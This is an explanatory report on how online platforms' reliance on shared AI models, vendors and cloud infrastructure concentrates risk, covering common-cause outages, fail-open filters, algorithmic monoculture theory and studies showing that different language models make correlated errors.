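# Shared AI models and computing in online platforms: concentration and the risk of common failure

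## How online platforms use AI models, and what those models depend on

Social networks, search engines and messaging services handle far more text, images and video than people could review. They use artificial intelligence (AI) models to remove spam and abuse, rank feeds, translate posts and answer questions. Many start from a foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to their own tasks. Many also rent the model, the computers that run it, or both. Two rival services can therefore depend on the same model, vendor, data source, data centre or network. A fault in such a shared dependency can affect both services at once.

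A failure in these AI models can take a platform offline, but it can also have less obvious effects. The models largely determine which content reaches which people, how fast it spreads, and what the platform removes or demotes. A filter that starts to misclassify ordinary posts changes what people can say, and it can do so for weeks before anyone notices.

### One post, from upload to screen

When someone in Brazil posts a photo with a line of Portuguese on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, the first models to process it are classifiers, which assign an input to a category, such as spam or not spam. In the code that X (2026) released in May, they detect spam, sort posts by category and enforce the platform's rules. Facebook and Instagram screen posts in a similar way. Their owner, Meta, recently began testing filters built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots,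 according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, as Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains.

When a reader in Canada opens the app, X gathers candidates for the feed. Some are recent posts from accounts the reader follows. A retrieval model finds the others by turning the reader's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picking the posts whose numbers match best. A ranking model next estimates fifteen probabilities for each candidate, among them that the reader will like it, reply to it, mute its author or report it. The score is a weighted sum:

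score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed after a final filter removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore.

X calls the ranker "Grok-based", after the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranker took the code for its network design from an early version of Grok, but models with the same design can learn quite different things. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann called the published code less transparent than it might look.

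The Canadian reader knows no Portuguese, so a translation model runs next. This model is Grok itself, which has replaced Google Translate as X's main source of translations, according to Social Media Today. If the reader had typed a query instead of scrolling, a search model would have selected the matching posts. A reader can also ask an assistant to summarize a long thread. On X, that assistant is the @grok bot, whose instructions xAI publishes.

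### The layers underneath

In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the industry into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and the applications that people use. They are interested in markets. A slightly different division works better for studying failures, because a model and the company that serves it can fail separately, and requests also have to cross a network to reach the model.

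**Training data.** Two services share this layer when their models were trained on the same web pages or labelled examples, even if by different companies. Both models may well have the same weaknesses, such as handling a dialect poorly because it is rare in the data. Shared data will not make the services go down together, since a finished model no longer needs it. Gambacorta and Shreeti find that data are less concentrated than chips or cloud computing, but that the advantage is shifting towards large firms as public text runs short and private user data become more valuable.

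**Model weights.** Weights are the numbers that training produces, and strictly speaking they are the model. Two platforms with no connection to each other can each run a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. One copy can keep running when the other crashes, but both will make the same mistake on the same post unless further training has changed one of them.

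Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, says that most platforms fine-tune a few foundation models (train them a little further on their own examples) instead of developing their own. Wisniak sees a major danger in this, because a developer's early decisions affect all of those platforms. Wisniak's example is that platforms have disproportionately treated Palestine-related content as terrorist material. If a foundation model has learned this bias, it will spread to every platform that uses the model and does not train the bias out. The mechanism is plausible, but how much bias survives fine-tuning has to be measured.

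Licences affect which platforms can share a model. Meta gives away its Llama models, but Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the licence covers only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users. They interpret this limit as a way to stop competing social networks from benefiting.

**The vendor and its interface.** Many platforms don't hold the model's weights. Their software sends text to a vendor through an application programming interface (API), and the vendor's machines run the model and return the result. Services that use the same vendor share its login system, usage limits, update schedule and any software it adds around the model. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, one content filtering system covers all the models that Microsoft sells directly, except audio models, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A platform that buys two of these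 models as a precaution therefore still depends on one filtering system.

**Data centres and chips.** Two services count as sharing a data centre if their own software, or their vendors' software, runs in the same building or regional cluster of buildings. A power or cooling fault there can stop both, whatever models they use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three quarters of the global cloud market by Gambacorta and Shreeti's figures, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for AI chips. Sharing a chip maker creates a much weaker link than sharing a building. If Nvidia stopped shipping chips, those already installed would keep working, and platforms would face a shortage only when they needed more. However, a flaw in the chips' design, or in the software that drives them, could affect chips already in use.

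**The network.** To reach the data centre, a reader's phone depends on the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address, the cables, and the delivery companies that relay traffic and block attacks. Gambacorta and Shreeti leave this layer out, which is reasonable in a study of AI markets. A study of failures should include it because a network fault can keep readers from using a model that is working normally.

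Some of these ties are indirect, and a platform may not know it has them. Korinek and Vipra describe an exclusive contract under which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran on Microsoft's cloud in 2024. A platform that bought its model from OpenAI and rented its own servers from Microsoft therefore depended on Microsoft's cloud for both.

### Concentration and common failure

Concentration means that only a few firms supply a needed component, whether or not anything has failed. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once because of one fault in something they share, and it can happen even where supply is not concentrated.

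The concentration of a market does not show whether the companies that buy from it will fail together. Nvidia's market is extremely concentrated, yet a processor that burns out in one company's data centre leaves every other company's processors running. A country with twenty hosting firms of equal size would not worry a competition authority, but if two rival messaging services rented from the same firm, a fire in its machine room would take both offline.

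Concentration makes customers likely to share a supplier by accident. If supplier i has market share sᵢ, and two customers choose independently in proportion to those shares, the chance that they pick the same supplier is Σ sᵢ². Competition authorities use this sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure concentration. For the twenty equal hosts it is 5%. For generative AI at the end of 2023, Korinek and Vipra show ChatGPT with 39% of spending and Microsoft's products with 30%, and both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 series. If the two are counted as one supplier, the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same family of models was at least 48% (0.69²). Real platforms also copy each other's choices, which would push the figure up. The chance that such a pair fails together requires a separate calculation.

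### Why platforms share

Mostly it is cheaper. Korinek and Vipra split the cost of a foundation model into three parts: a large fixed cost F for pre-training (the first, general round of training), a smaller fixed cost A for adapting the model to each use, and a low running cost c for each request. A platform that does all of this alone and makes q requests pays, per request, an average of

(F + A)/q + c

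If n platforms of the same size share one pre-trained model, F/q shrinks to F/(nq) and the rest stays as it was.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If a platform spent that much on a model and used it to check a million posts a day for a year, the training alone would cost about 36 cents per post. Renting was far cheaper. In September 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of output from its GPT-4o model, so a fifty-token verdict on a post cost a twentieth of a cent, not counting the charge for reading the post. A platform that only needs to catch spam can use a small special-purpose filter, which costs much less to train than a frontier model. Platforms that want a general model to handle many languages and many kinds of abuse face a training cost closer to that of Gemini Ultra.

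An earlier version of the same research, the Brookings Institution working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), concludes that the market for the most advanced models tends towards concentration because fixed costs are high and running costs are very low. The market may even tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Firms also gain an advantage from being first and from making several models. Among the dangers the paper lists is systemic risk, if a single model or a small set of them comes into use throughout the economy. However, a producer with few rivals is under less pressure to release products quickly and may spend more on safety.

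The forecast has proved only partly correct. In 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra noted that many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The OECD also finds that prices for language models are falling and that the lead has changed hands repeatedly, but that computing power, data and skills are highly concentrated.

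Fixed costs have climbed steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an analysis from November 2026, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. But only part of such spending pays for a finished model. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for finding out what works. A competitor that learns what works can avoid a good deal of that spending, which weakens the case for natural monopoly.

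Competition among a dozen developers gives a platform more choice and lower prices, and lower prices give it less reason to build its own model instead of sharing one with other platforms. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under eighteen months.

The need for chips also leads platforms to rely on other firms. Korinek and Vipra expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck for training frontier models, and they observe that skilled engineers prefer employers who already have it. A platform without computing power or skilled engineers rents from a firm that has both. Leaving that firm is expensive because cloud companies charge customers to move data out and tie them to proprietary software, as Gambacorta and Shreeti describe.

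Small platforms also lack the staff to build their own filters. A forum with ten employees receives the same kinds of spam, threats and illegal images as a giant network, but it has nobody to label examples or test a filter in twenty languages, so a rented classifier may be the only one it can have. Large platforms can be short of staff too. Wayt, in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok*, reported that X's engineering team for systems against spam, influence campaigns and illegal content had shrunk from more than 100 people to fewer than 20, and that X then laid off half of those. Replacing a rented model with an in-house one takes the resources of a company like Meta, which reportedly moved its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

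### How a dependency fails

An outage is the simplest case: the component stops responding, requests time out or return errors, and engineers usually know within minutes.

Silent degradation is harder to catch. The system keeps running but gives worse results, with no error message. After an update, for example, a classifier might start to pass a type of scam it used to block. Meta says it tracks the accuracy of its models after deployment and watches for unexpected changes. A platform that rents its model has to run such checks from outside, perhaps without knowing that the vendor has changed anything.

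The third kind is withdrawal, when the supplier ends a product or stops serving a customer. Suppliers often give notice. Microsoft, for example, set 26 August 2026 as the retirement date for a trial version of one of its AI software kits and gave customers a guide to the replacement. Switching takes customers some working hours, but those who miss the date have an outage that the supplier will not fix.

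When a filter stops working, the platform's software may let every post through, which is called failing open, or hold every post back, which is called failing closed. If 2 posts in 100 break the rules, failing open shows readers those 2, while failing closed also hides the 98 that are fine. Most people would accept failing open for holiday pictures shared among friends, but the case for failing closed is much stronger for a filter that screens for images of child abuse.

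X's feed has a fail-closed rule that drops any post whose core data the system could not fetch, so if the store that holds those data went down, posts would disappear from the feed. Azure's content filter does the opposite. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft explains, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response carries code 200, the standard web code for success, and the only sign of the problem is an error entry. Unless a customer has written code to check for that entry, its software would treat the unfiltered response as normal. The filter screens what people ask a model and what the model writes back, so on a social network an outage would affect summaries and answers more than the posts themselves.

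## Why a shared component makes failures coincide

Suppose that each of five platforms has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail on the same day is

p⁵ = 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or about one day in 27 million years. Now suppose that a fraction b = 0.2 of each platform's failures comes from a part that all five use, such as a cloud region. When that part fails, all five platforms go down, so the chance of a total failure is about

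bp = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

or one day in 500.

Each platform still fails on one day in a hundred, so the expected number of failures per day across the five is still 0.05. The chance that at least one platform is down on a given day drops from 4.9% to 4.1%, because some failures that used to fall on separate days now fall together. An engineer watching one platform's uptime would see no change. But someone who keeps a second app as a backup would lose much of that protection, since the chance that the second is down when the first is down rises from 1% to about 21%.

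Adding platforms doesn't help either. If failures were independent, a sixth platform would make a total failure a hundred times less likely, but with the shared part the chance stays near 0.002 however many platforms there are. Even if b were only 0.001, meaning that one failure in a thousand came from the shared part, a total failure of five platforms would still be 100,000 times as likely as p⁵, the chance if failures were independent.

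The number of platforms that fail at once has the variance

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

where n is the number of platforms and r is the correlation between the failures of any two. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the example r is about 0.2, so the variance is 1.8 times what independent failures would give. That sounds mild beside a 20-million-fold rise in the chance of total failure, and anyone worried about the worst case should look at bp itself.

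The formula also connects failures with market concentration. Suppose the failures of two platforms have correlation ρ if they share a supplier and are independent otherwise. If platforms choose suppliers at random in proportion to market share, the average r is ρ times the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to work out when a group does better if some of its members use a less accurate model. The setting is farming, but the algebra is general. The group's loss includes the average error and a penalty, with weight λ, for errors that push everyone the same way at once. Take two models with expected errors e₁ < e₂ and many users. Moving a few users to the worse model reduces the group's loss if

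λ > (e₂ − e₁) / (2ρe₁)

With errors of 0.04 and 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. If λ is 1, a third of the users should be on the worse model. The advantage of using both models shrinks, and can vanish, if they tend to make the same mistakes, as different language models often do. A platform that bears only the losses from its own errors has no reason to choose the worse model, so this kind of variety is unlikely to arise by itself.

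### Failing the same person

An outage affects all of a platform's users. A classifier's mistake affects one post, and its author can try another platform, which is no help if that platform's classifier makes the same mistake. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this problem outcome homogenization and proposed a measure of it:

H = (rate at which all systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

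Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i, and the denominator is the overlap expected if the systems' errors were independent. H is 1 when the actual overlap equals the expected overlap, and higher when the systems fail the same people more often than expected.

Suppose three platforms each wrongly remove 5% of posts, and all three remove the same 1%. If their filters erred independently, all three would remove 0.05³ = 0.000125 of posts, or 125 in a million. Here they remove 10,000 in a million, so H is 0.01 / 0.000125 = 80.

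H depends on the error rate as well as the overlap, so a large H does not always mean a large overlap. Three identical filters would have an H of 400 if their error rate were 5%, but 10,000 if it were 1%. The ratio highlights the few people whom very accurate systems all fail, as Bommasani and colleagues intended, but it makes accurate and inaccurate systems hard to compare.

They then tested whether sharing components raises H, starting with training data. Using US census records, they trained models to predict whether a person has a job, a low income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each had their own sample from the same population. Accuracy was nearly identical, but across three datasets and four types of model, the models that shared a sample generally failed more of the same people,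 with some exceptions. The gap closed as the samples grew, because large random samples from one population look alike. Two companies that each train on most of the public web may therefore get little variety from collecting their data separately.

The overlap was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that only compares error rates between groups could miss people whom every system fails.

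The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities. They expected failures to overlap more among models built on CLIP than among models trained from scratch, but found less overlap. They guess that the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the small celebrity dataset, and that CLIP's much broader training reduced the effect of those quirks. Among the models built on CLIP, failures overlapped more for those that left it unchanged and added a simple classifier than for those that fine-tuned it.

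Leaving the foundation model unchanged also gave the most overlap in tests of the language model RoBERTa on four text tasks, including hate speech detection. These tests had no version trained from scratch, so they cannot show whether sharing RoBERTa raised the overlap. They do show that the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to overlap, because a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged gave about as much overlap as fine-tuning all of them.

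These experiments suggest that how a platform adapts a foundation model matters a good deal. A platform that puts a thin classifier on a frozen backbone (the pretrained model underneath) probably inherits more of the backbone's blind spots than one that retrains the whole model. However, the models in each experiment did different jobs. Rival platforms' filters do much the same job, so their errors may overlap more than those in the experiments.

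### Commercial systems that fail together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++, three for each of three tasks, on eleven datasets. On every dataset, the three systems were all wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The table shows five of the datasets. H, the "if independent" column and the last column are calculated from the error rates published in the paper. The last column is the fraction of the best system's errors that the other two systems also made.

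| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed | H | Best system's errors that both rivals made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| Sentiment, YELP | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 | 49% |
| Sentiment, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| Facial emotion, FER+ | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 | 42% |
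| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |

H ranges from 3 to about 260, largely because the spoken-command systems are so accurate. The last column varies much less. When the best system is wrong, there is often about an even chance that the other two are both wrong as well.

Improving individual models did little to reduce shared failures. Toups and colleagues followed the systems from 2020 to 2022. When a system improved, cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did. When Amazon's sentiment system improved on the WAIMAI dataset, it corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but started getting 78 others wrong that its rivals were already failing.

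None of this proves that the vendors share anything. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Connor Toups said the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind these products. Rivals can also make the same mistakes because some cases are hard for everyone. On 656 photos of skin lesions, the mistakes of two board-certified dermatologists overlapped even more than those of two AI models. However, the models' joint failures exceeded the chance rate by 8.2 percentage points on the darkest skin and fell below it by 1.5 points on the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

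Difficulty alone can produce a large H. Suppose that, in the example of three platforms that each wrongly remove 5% of posts, a tenth of posts are hard to judge, perhaps because they are sarcastic. Each filter wrongly removes 41% of the hard posts and 1% of the rest, for an average of 5%. Even if the filters have nothing in common and err independently on every post, about 0.69% of posts will be wrongly removed by all three, and H will be 55. Differences in difficulty could therefore account for most of the H of 80 in the earlier example.

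Toups and colleagues think the difficulty of some cases explains part of their results. For difficulty to explain all of the results, about a quarter of the cases would have to be about 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they consider extreme. All three systems also failed on some faces that human annotators had agreed about.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, are more sceptical of any comparison with independence. When they let questions differ in difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement between AI models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But allowing for difficulty can also hide real similarity. They trained 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict people's incomes. Compared only with each other, the forests seemed unrelated, because anyone whose income they all got wrong counted as a hard case. The similarity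 appeared once the comparison included other types of model.

When three platforms wrongly remove the same post, their filters may share a blind spot, or the post may be hard for any filter to classify. The difference matters to a platform choosing a second vendor, because another vendor helps with a shared blind spot but does little for hard-to-classify posts.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

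In the arithmetic so far, sharing changes who suffers from errors and when, and leaves the average alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can also lower the average quality of decisions, on ordinary days when nothing has broken. They study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. (Bommasani and colleagues extend the term to algorithms built from the same parts.)

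Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can make its own list with a private evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent lists of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the first person on either list is, on average, better than the second person on that list.
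- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate list.

The proof starts by supposing that your rival uses an algorithm exactly as accurate as a private evaluator. If you hire first, it makes no difference whether you use the algorithm or your own evaluator. If you hire second, the algorithm gives you the second name on its list, while your own evaluator gives you its first choice unless your rival has just hired that person. By the first condition, your own evaluator is better in this case.

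A nearly perfect algorithm beats a private evaluator whatever your rival does. Since the payoffs change smoothly as the algorithm becomes more accurate, there is some level of accuracy between the starting point and near perfection at which you don't mind which you use.

At that level, the total quality of the two people hired with the algorithm, W(AA), is the same as what you would expect to get from a private evaluator when hiring first, U(H), plus what you would expect from it when hiring after a rival with the algorithm, U(AH). If both firms use private evaluators, only the second term changes, to U(HH), because the rival ahead of you is now less accurate. By the second condition that is an improvement, so

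W(AA) = U(H) + U(AH) < U(H) + U(HH) = W(HH)

Finally, if the algorithm becomes very slightly better still, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total remains lower than with two private evaluators.

A small example has three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair in the wrong order makes a list less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the private evaluators, who put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 2.2 for the algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

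| | Rival uses a private evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses a private evaluator** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 1.239 instead of 1.241. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver has a reason to take it.

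The loss here is about 0.2%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case where it is about 4%, and another with three firms where the comparison is roughly 0.552 against 0.551. In Plackett–Luce, another common ranking model, sharing has no effect. They also construct cases in which the firms' total turns from positive to negative, but the theorem gives no reason to think the typical loss is large.

### From job candidates to posts

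The theorem depends on one firm's choice removing a candidate from the other firm's pool. But if Facebook keeps a post up, X can keep it up too, so neither has to settle for its second choice. The second condition in the proof therefore does not apply. The total number of correct decisions is the sum of each platform's correct decisions, so a more accurate shared filter has to raise the total.

A more accurate shared filter can still make things worse for the people it fails. Suppose two platforms have independent filters that each wrongly remove 5% of posts, and both switch to a shared filter that wrongly removes 4%. For every hundred posts submitted to both platforms, wrong removals fall from 10 to 8, but the share of posts wrongly removed from both rises from 0.25% to 4%. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on how important it is that a post stays visible on at least one platform,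 which average accuracy does not measure.

Feeds are closer to hiring, because the places at the top are scarce. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention potential hit songs among the things that shared rankings can overlook. But places are scarce only within each feed, so the same song can be at the top of all of them. In a freight market, a popular haulier runs out of capacity and customers have to look elsewhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated such a market and found that AI agents initially agreed as strongly as theory predicts, but whether they kept agreeing depended on prices, capacities and other features of the market. Posts have no capacity limit, so feeds lack one of the forces that could break up a consensus.

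Competition for users can also make platforms more alike. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) considers rivals that each adapt the same pretrained model. In one example, three providers guess which of two answers a user wants, and users go to a provider that guesses right. 60% of users want answer A and 40% want B. If the model can't tell users apart, the best single guess is A, which is wrong for 40% of them. But all users can still get the answer they want, because a provider that switches to B gets 40% of the market instead of the third it would get if all three offered A.

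Suppose a better model now splits the users into two equal groups. In the first, 60% want B, and in the second, 80% want A. The best single set of guesses is now wrong for only 30% of users, but no provider offers B to the second group, because the 20% who want it make up less than a third of that group. This leaves a tenth of all users without a provider that suits them. In general, with m providers, a minority in a recognizable group goes unserved if it is smaller than 1/m of that group.

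This example fits social networks better than the hiring model does. Every platform might decide that it isn't worth running a filter that can interpret posts in an uncommon dialect. In the example, users can move freely to whichever provider suits them, but people on a social network tend to stay where their friends are, so a platform may have even less to gain from serving a minority well.

### The defence of monoculture, applied to speech

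Raghavan has since co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which examines objections about exclusion, agency and information, mostly in hiring, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose.

Critics say that if all firms use one algorithm, anyone it rejects is shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs determines how many people are left without one. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. They accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would get jobs under many algorithms, but point out that this assumes extra jobs.

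Moderation uses a fixed score, or something like it. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025) describes how platforms set a common boundary for harmful content and apply it to everyone. There is no set number of posts to keep, so taking one down does not make room for another. The reply about jobs therefore does not help here, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the same problem in the similar case of film awards. One actor could win every award, so juries that shared a ranking would probably exclude more people than juries that did not.

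They expect competition to reduce this, because nobody would watch a second awards ceremony with the same winners. Platforms do compete on how strict their rules are, but they seem less likely to compete on avoiding mistaken removals, because most users never hear about them.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely than the use of many algorithms to shut out a whole social group. A candidate can be second on every firm's list and still end up without a job, so using many algorithms doesn't guarantee that no one is excluded. It protects posts much better, because a post disappears everywhere only if every filter rejects it.

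One of their points does apply to platforms. Bias is easier to trace when a single algorithm makes the decisions, and one correction fixes it for everyone. This assumes that the platforms know they use the same algorithm and that someone outside the vendor can test it.

**Agency.** When firms share one algorithm, everyone who tries to game it has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a job seeker facing many algorithms might still pick one firm and game its test, and that averaging several algorithms into one would make gaming harder. The first answer is weak for spam, because a spammer wants to reach as many people as possible, and a wording that gets past a shared filter works on every platform that uses it. The second is stronger, because the wording would have to fool the average of several models.

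Some also worry that a single algorithm leaves people no way to improve their chances. This seems less serious for posts than for careers, because someone who finds out why a shared filter removed a harmless post can reword it, and the new wording should work on every platform that uses the filter.

Many independent judges have more information between them than one judge does. According to *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), theoretical work often finds that monoculture hurts decision-makers by discarding some of that information. Hedden and Raghavan partly agree. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality, but firms that shared the average of all the estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan add that firms free to seek their own information will do so when it benefits them,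 which limits how bad a monoculture can get.

The averaging argument applies to moderation. A vendor that combined several different models could offer a filter more accurate than any of them, but it would have to pay for them all, and the filter's remaining mistakes would still hit every customer at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have a range of equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so there may be plenty to combine.

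The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that it stops exploration. If a good option does badly in its first few trials, an algorithm that always picks what looks best will stop trying it and never correct the mistake. They prove that, over a long enough period, people who all learn from one pool of results are more likely to misjudge which of two options is best than people split into separate groups. The theorem concerns cases where everyone can choose the same option, as with feeds, unlike hiring, where firms have to try different candidates because they can't all employ the same one. If platforms share a system, a new musician whose first song does badly may not get another chance on any of them.

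Large platforms already reduce this risk by showing some content they don't expect to do best, and differences in users' tastes also help. The theorem is about shared results and gives little reason to avoid a shared starting point, since even the separate groups in the model begin with the same initial data. Two platforms that start from the same pretrained ranker and then learn only from their own users would count as separate groups. They would count as a single group if a vendor pooled what it learned from both platforms' users.

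## How often different language models make the same mistakes

A second AI supplier can keep a platform running when the first goes down. It can also catch the first supplier's mistakes, but only if the two companies' models tend to make different ones. Researchers have tested this mainly with exam questions, and found that models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance.

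The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used three datasets:

- 349 models listed by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of them with ten options.
- 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered 14,042 questions with four options.
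- 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand for comparison.

For the exam questions, the researchers counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Leaving out correct answers keeps two good models from looking alike just because both are usually right. On average, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with a third and 12.7% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On the résumés, the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

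Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, but had no clear effect on the résumés. Sharing an architecture, or basic network design, raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset where the architectures were known. Higher accuracy also raised agreement, and the effect was larger on Helm than on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate, the regression estimate would be 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises the estimate from 40% to 45%.

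Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Text-unicorn, made by Google, and Palmyra X v3, made by the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A platform would have gained almost no variety by buying both.

They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, compared with only 0.3% if the firms chose independently. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models clearly helped, but much less than independent choices would, although some of the applicants without interviews may have been a poor fit for the job.

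### Why more accurate models agree more

A weak model gets many questions wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and its wrong answers are spread across the options. A stronger model has fewer such gaps, so a larger share of its errors is on questions with a plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may choose those more often.

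In a hypothetical test with four options per question, every model picks the same tempting wrong answer on 20 questions. On another 1,000, each model fails independently and picks a wrong option at random.

| | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing an ordinary question | 20% | 5% |
| Total errors by each model | 220 | 70 |
| Questions both get wrong | 60 | 22.5 |
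| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 56% | 93% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other also gets wrong | 27% | 32% |

Agreement rises steeply even though the number of shared errors falls by more than half. If real models behave like this, platforms should see fewer mistakes as models improve, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain. This is not a reason to buy a worse model, since firms in the hiring simulations did best with each company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

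### What a second supplier adds

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When two models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes is p + ρ(1 − p). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation.

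Three studies from 2026 measured ρ within and across model families, which mostly correspond to companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of school and maths questions and on a harder exam, MMLU-Pro. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open-weight models could tell true statements from false ones, using simple classifiers to read each model's answer from its internal activity. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a pair of models that each err on 5% of cases.

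| Test | ρ, same family | ρ, different families | Errors shared, same family | Errors shared, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 55% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 43% | 41% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 46% | 42% |
| True or false | 0.36 | 0.26 | 39% | 30% |

If the models' errors were independent, the last two columns would both be 5%. A second model therefore catches perhaps half to two thirds of the first one's errors, and buying it from a different company adds only a little. Even this assumes the second model is as accurate as the first. In the true-or-false test, choosing a model from a different family only cut the rate at which both models accepted a false statement from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly.

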